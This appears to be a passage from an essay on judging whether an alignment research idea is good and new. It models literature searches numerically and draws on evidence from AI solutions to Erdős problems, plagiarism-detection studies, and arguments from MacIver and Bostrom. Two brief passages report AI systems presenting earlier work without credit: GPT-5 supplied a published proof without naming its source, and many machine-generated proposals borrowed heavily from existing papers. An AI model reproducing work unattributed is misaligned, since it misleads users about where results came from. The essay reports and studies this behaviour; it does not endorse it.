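An empty search can also raise the chance that an idea is good. In an area full of tempting mistakes, bad ideas might attract three attempts each and good ones only one. An empty search would then raise that chance from 10% to 35%.

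All this assumes that a search is equally likely to find attempts at good and bad ideas, which is doubtful because researchers seldom publish failures. Suppose that every idea attracts two attempts on average, and that a search finds 80% of the attempts at good ideas but only 20% of those at bad ones. If the search finds no attempts, the chance that the idea is good falls from 10% to 3.2%, because it depends on how many attempts the search could have found.

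The next table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Obvious idea | Unobvious idea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| g is 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 4.4% | 29% |
| g is 0.02 | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| d is 0.5 instead of 0.8 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| d is 0.95 | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| a is half as large | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| a is twice as large | 0.06% | 8.6% |
| b is as large as a | 5.5% | 9.8% |

The unobvious idea's chance of being good and new depends almost entirely on g, so the researcher would learn more from a quick trial than from a longer search. If a good idea has an 80% chance of passing a two-week test and a bad one has a 20% chance, passing would raise the unobvious idea's chance of being good and new from 9.5% to about 29%, but the obvious idea's chance only to 4.5%.

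The quality of the search has little effect on either answer. For the obvious idea, the result stays between 0.5% and 1.5% whatever the value of d. But a weak search makes the project more likely to repeat earlier work. If an obvious idea turns out to be good, the chance that the search missed an earlier attempt is 78% when d is 0.5 and 14% when d is 0.95. A thorough search is worth doing mainly because it may find the earlier paper before the researcher spends months repeating it.

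The formula also allows several attempts at the same idea, although people often stop once somebody has published. If the first attempt always prevented others, the search would have only one attempt to find, and the obvious idea's chance of being good and new would be 1.1% instead of 1.2%.

Researchers may not know which kind of idea they have, because ideas tend to feel obvious to the people who have just had them. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely before searching should put the chance that the idea is good and new at about 7.0% after a search that finds nothing. This is above the midpoint between 1.2% and 9.5% because the empty search raises the chance that the idea is unobvious from 50% to 70%.

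### How often searches miss earlier work

The best recent evidence on failed searches comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems and conjectures, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website that labels each one open or solved. "Open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. A researcher with an unworked idea is in a very similar position.

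Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI system on the 700 problems that still had the label in December 2025. It returned 212 answers that its own checker rated as possibly correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask, and 8 of those 13 problems already had a solution in the literature.

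In five of the eight cases, the system found the published solution. The other three are a better test, because the system worked out an answer itself and people found the earlier one afterwards. Five more of its answers seemed to be new, so three of the eight solutions it worked out itself already existed.

A public wiki gives a similar proportion from a larger group. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, counts the wiki's entries up to the end of June 2026. AI systems had worked on 57 Erdős problems with little human help, and no comparable earlier work had been found. For 24 others, or 30% of the total, somebody later found such work. The count is rough, because the wiki includes partial and unverified solutions, and a problem can appear in more than one category.

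These proportions are probably too low. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but further searching and advice from outside experts reduced the number to five. They also think it highly plausible that people found the remaining five solutions years ago and never published them because they did not seem important enough. Searching the literature took the team more effort than checking the mathematics.

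The missed solutions were in places where few people would look. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settled one problem, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked about it. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to a third in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025), which discusses Hall's counterexample, invites readers to look for other problems that were solved before they were posed. Language models can help with this search because, as Scientific American reports, they find proofs that never mention Erdős.

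None of this gives d directly. If a search finds no earlier solution, the chance that a good idea is new is e^(−a(1 − d)). Five new solutions out of eight would make a(1 − d) about 0.47. That could mean that each problem had about 2.4 earlier solutions on average and the first search detected 80% of them, or that each had about one and the search detected half. The sample is also tiny, and it leaves out problems that were too hard for the system, which are less likely to have a forgotten solution.

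Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested more directly whether automated searches can detect copied ideas. They had a language model rewrite each of 480 papers on language processing as a research proposal that disguised its source. The common method, in which a model writes queries for the database Semantic Scholar and compares the proposal with the results, caught 51% with one model and 69% with another. OpenScholar, a specialised academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals they received.

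When Gupta and Pruthi gave the models the proposal and the original side by side, the models recognised the copy 89% of the time, so their main difficulty was finding the original. The models dated from 2024, and current ones probably search better. The deliberate disguise also made the task harder than finding an honest duplicate. But every source was a published paper, so the test provides no evidence about attempts that nobody wrote up.

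In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 specialists to examine 50 machine-generated proposals and papers, and told them to assume the ideas had a source and look for it. The specialists judged that 24% copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work, counting only cases that the earlier authors confirmed, or 36% including unconfirmed cases. One proposal on measuring a model's uncertainty used a "resonance graph", which was the weighted adjacency matrix from an existing paper. Reviewers in an earlier study had read that proposal without noticing the match, probably because they were scoring its novelty and had not been told to look for a source. Being told to do so may have made Gupta and Pruthi's reviewers too suspicious, since the earlier authors sharply lowered four of the specialists' scores.

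People can miss an earlier result even on a question they know well. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes an account by researchers who had wondered for years about the smallest number of checks that a certain type of code needs. They solved the problem with the help of a GPT-5 proof for half of the answer, but soon learned that the same result had been public for nearly three years. GPT-5 had given them the published proof without naming its source. When they later described the problem afresh and asked GPT-5 about it, it named the paper, which was titled "Graph-Codes", while the researchers had been calling theirs a clique-avoiding code.

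It helps to ask a colleague "who has done this?" instead of "is this new?" For an alignment idea, it also helps to ask people at AI companies about unpublished attempts and current projects, which no database contains.

These missing attempts suggest that 0.8 is a high estimate of d. Suppose that of 100 attempts at alignment ideas, 50 appeared in familiar terms, 20 appeared under other names, 20 never appeared and 10 are still under way. A search that finds all the familiar ones, half of the renamed ones and none of the others has a d of 0.6. The chance of being good and new is then 1.0% for the obvious idea and 9.4% for the unobvious one, nearly the same as before. But if the obvious idea is good, the chance that somebody has already tried it rises from 45% to 70%.

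### Asking why nobody has thought of it before

Nobody knows the chance that an unworked idea is good and new, so a researcher needs a way to guess it. In *Novelty Requires Explanation*, the programmer David MacIver suggests asking why, if an idea is both new and interesting, nobody has thought of it before. He argues that if many people have worked on a problem for a long time and could have found the solution, one of them probably would have. He therefore dismisses most news of simple solutions to famous old problems without reading it.

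MacIver accepts several explanations for why a good idea might still be new. Few people may have worked on the problem, although that can be a sign that it isn't interesting. The idea may build on a recent discovery, so nobody has had much time to develop it. It may need knowledge from another field. Or it may look discouraging at first, so others gave up before it worked.

His main example is his own software-testing tool, Hypothesis. He thinks between 100 and 200 people worked on that type of testing, and that the central idea had been available for about 20 years. Simple versions of the idea work very badly. In one of his experiments, a version only slightly simpler than his own failed completely on the easiest benchmark.

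These answers can be turned into a rough value for a:

a = people × years × chance that one person tries the idea in one year

With 150 people and 20 years, there were at most about 3,000 person-years in which somebody else could have invented Hypothesis. If the chance per person-year was one in 10,000, a figure chosen for illustration, a would be 0.3, and there would be a 74% chance that nobody had tried it. Luck would then be enough to explain MacIver's success, and he says himself that somebody is bound to get lucky fairly often.

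His question is most useful for obvious ideas. Among ideas with a = 3, only about 5% of the good ones would have gone untried, so a researcher who thinks they have found one should have a specific reason why everyone else missed it. But at a = 0.1, about 90% of good ideas would have gone untried, and it would be surprising if somebody had already tried a particular one.

The rates of rediscovery suggest that many ideas are of the second kind. At 2.5% a year, in the middle of Clancy's range for ordinary papers, an idea whose ingredients have been available for four years would have had 0.1 discoverers on average. The rate would have to be 30 times higher for that average to reach 3. There are more attempts than discoveries, because some people try an idea and give up, and popular topics in machine learning may also have much higher rates. Still, MacIver says he ought to check how often people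 miss elementary results, and the Erdős problems provide some evidence that they do. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems their system solved had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them.

Those were mostly minor problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of harder problems that Bloom selected, describes many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved as obscure and forgotten until his website made them popular. It makes three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture, which is a harder case for MacIver.

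Erdős first asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. He returned to the problem often and offered $500 for an answer. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Bloom describes it as a natural question that had resisted proof for decades before an AI system showed that the expected answer was wrong. According to Bloom, the disproof required, among other things, enough familiarity with class field theory, an advanced part of number theory, to recognise that existing results could settle a suitably phrased question.

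So a solution can go unfound for 80 years on a problem that many capable people know. This is consistent with MacIver's test, since he allows for knowledge from another field. He gives the similar example of Thomas Royen, who proved an inequality that others had tried to prove for more than 50 years, using technical results that few of them knew. But the case is a reason to estimate *a* from how many people tried the particular idea rather than from how popular the problem is. Hundreds of researchers may have worked on sycophancy in language models while only two or three knew enough about some other subject to try a method from it.

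A researcher who finds no prior work on an idea can easily invent a reason for the gap, so they should write down an explanation before searching and then check it. If the idea needs a recent tool, the researcher can check when the tool was released. If it combines two fields, few papers should cite both. If simple versions of the idea look discouraging, the researcher can run one to see whether it fails. If benchmarks cannot measure success, as with many alignment problems, the researcher should be able to say how anyone would know that the idea had worked.

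### The value of having an idea earlier

Even a good, new idea may be worth little to the world if somebody else would have found it next month. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Haggstrom quotes at length. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He argues that a discovery only makes information available earlier, so its value is the value of having the information sooner. That value can still be large if people use the result at once, or if it opens the way to other important and urgent work.

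At a rediscovery rate of 2.5% a year, the first finder brings the idea forward by 40 years on average, compared with one year at a rate of one a year. An obvious idea attracts many attempts both earlier and later, so it is less likely to be good and new, and someone else would have found it soon anyway.

Haggstrom mostly agrees with Bostrom but sees a puzzle in the two proofs of Parisi's conjecture. Suppose that without either group, a proof would have come ten years later. Neither proof by itself brought the result forward, because the other appeared on the same day, but together they brought it forward by ten years. It seems strange that two contributions with no value individually should be valuable together.

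Much of the puzzle goes away if one values the decision to work on the problem instead of the outcome, because neither group then wasted its time. Suppose each group had an independent 50% chance of success. The second group then raises the chance of a proof from 50% to 75%, an expected gain of two and a half years when ten years are at stake.

A reader of Haggstrom's post raised the more practical objection that nobody knows when a result will be needed. Google's original method for ranking web pages relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. The theorem could have arrived 50 years later without much harm, but a delay of 200 years would have mattered. Haggstrom answered that researchers must set priorities under uncertainty anyway. Setting them may be slightly easier in alignment than in pure mathematics, because a method for making a particular type of AI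 system safe has an intended use and a rough date by which it will be needed.

### Deadlines and automated research

Suppose an alignment method can help only for the next five years, perhaps because AI systems will be too different or too widely deployed after that. The effect of this deadline depends on how the method is useful.

Some methods help a little in every year that people have them. If h is the rediscovery rate, the gain from finding such a method now, in years of use before a deadline T years away, is

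(1 − e^(−hT)) / h

Other methods matter only if they are ready on the day, for example because developers need them before they release a certain system. For these, an early discovery makes a difference only if nobody else would have found the method by then, and the chance of that is e^(−hT). The table uses a deadline of five years:

| Rate at which others would find it | Average wait, no deadline | Years of use gained before the deadline | Chance that nobody else has it by the deadline |
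|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 a year | 40 years | 4.7 | 88% |
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 3.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 a year | 2 years | 1.8 | 8% |
| 1 a year | 1 year | 1.0 | 0.7% |

For a method that helps every year, the deadline reduces the advantage of an idea that others would miss. The idea in the top row is worth 40 times as much as the one in the bottom row without a deadline, but less than five times as much with one. For a method that has to be ready by the deadline, the deadline increases that advantage. The top idea has an 88% chance of making a difference, and the bottom one has almost none.

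Combining these gains with the chance that each idea is good and new gives an expected gain for each. Suppose that each idea is a method that helps every year, and that others would find the unobvious one at a rate of 0.025 a year and the obvious one at a rate of 1 a year. The expected gain is then 0.44 years of use for the unobvious idea and 0.012 for the obvious one. For equal effort, the obvious idea would have to be about 37 times as useful per year to be the better project. That is possible, since ideas are often obvious because they would be so useful, but 37 times is a large difference.

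Automated research could shorten all of these waits. If AI systems start doing research in two years and find ideas 20 times as fast as people do now, the average wait for an idea with a rate of 0.025 a year would fall from 40 years to about four. The chance that nobody else finds it within five years would drop from 88% to 21%. The figures for the obvious idea would change little, because somebody would probably have found it before the AI systems started.

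Mathematics may be a preview for alignment research. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 research problems that remained open into 2026 and have since been solved. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 14 of the 34 solved in the first half of the year, and for 41 of the 76 solved from July to September. The collection isn't a fair sample of mathematics, because they found problems partly by searching public releases of AI solutions.

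When one AI system solves a problem, it also does not follow that any other system would soon have solved it. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 of the solved problems without internet access, and no agent solved more than seven of them. With internet access, they solved up to 27, nearly always by finding the published answer. The agents had limited budgets and often gave up early, so larger efforts would probably do better. But for now, a second discoverer may take longer to appear than the rapid progress suggests.

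Automation also makes it harder to interpret a search that finds no prior work. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from one of its models. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and the collection contains 719 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Many of the other attempts presumably left no trace that an outsider could find. If companies search for alignment methods in the same way, an idea might fail in a dozen private experiments and still look unworked. The expected numbers of attempts, a and b, would rise while d fell.

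Bostrom recommends leaving some questions to more capable successors and working now on those where an earlier answer makes a difference. A researcher could sort alignment ideas the same way. If an agent will be able to test an idea for a few dollars next year, and nothing depends on having the answer before then, publishing the idea may be enough. But a method for checking whether automated researchers are doing honest work has to exist before people rely on them, so people cannot leave it to those researchers to invent.

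Automated alignment researchers are also less likely to find hard-to-score ideas in the meantime, because they need a benchmark to improve on. If the discovery rate for such an idea stays at 0.025 a year while other rates rise twentyfold, finding it now still gains 4.7 of the five years before the deadline. But the researcher who works on it has no benchmark either, and may need most of those years to find out whether the idea is any good.
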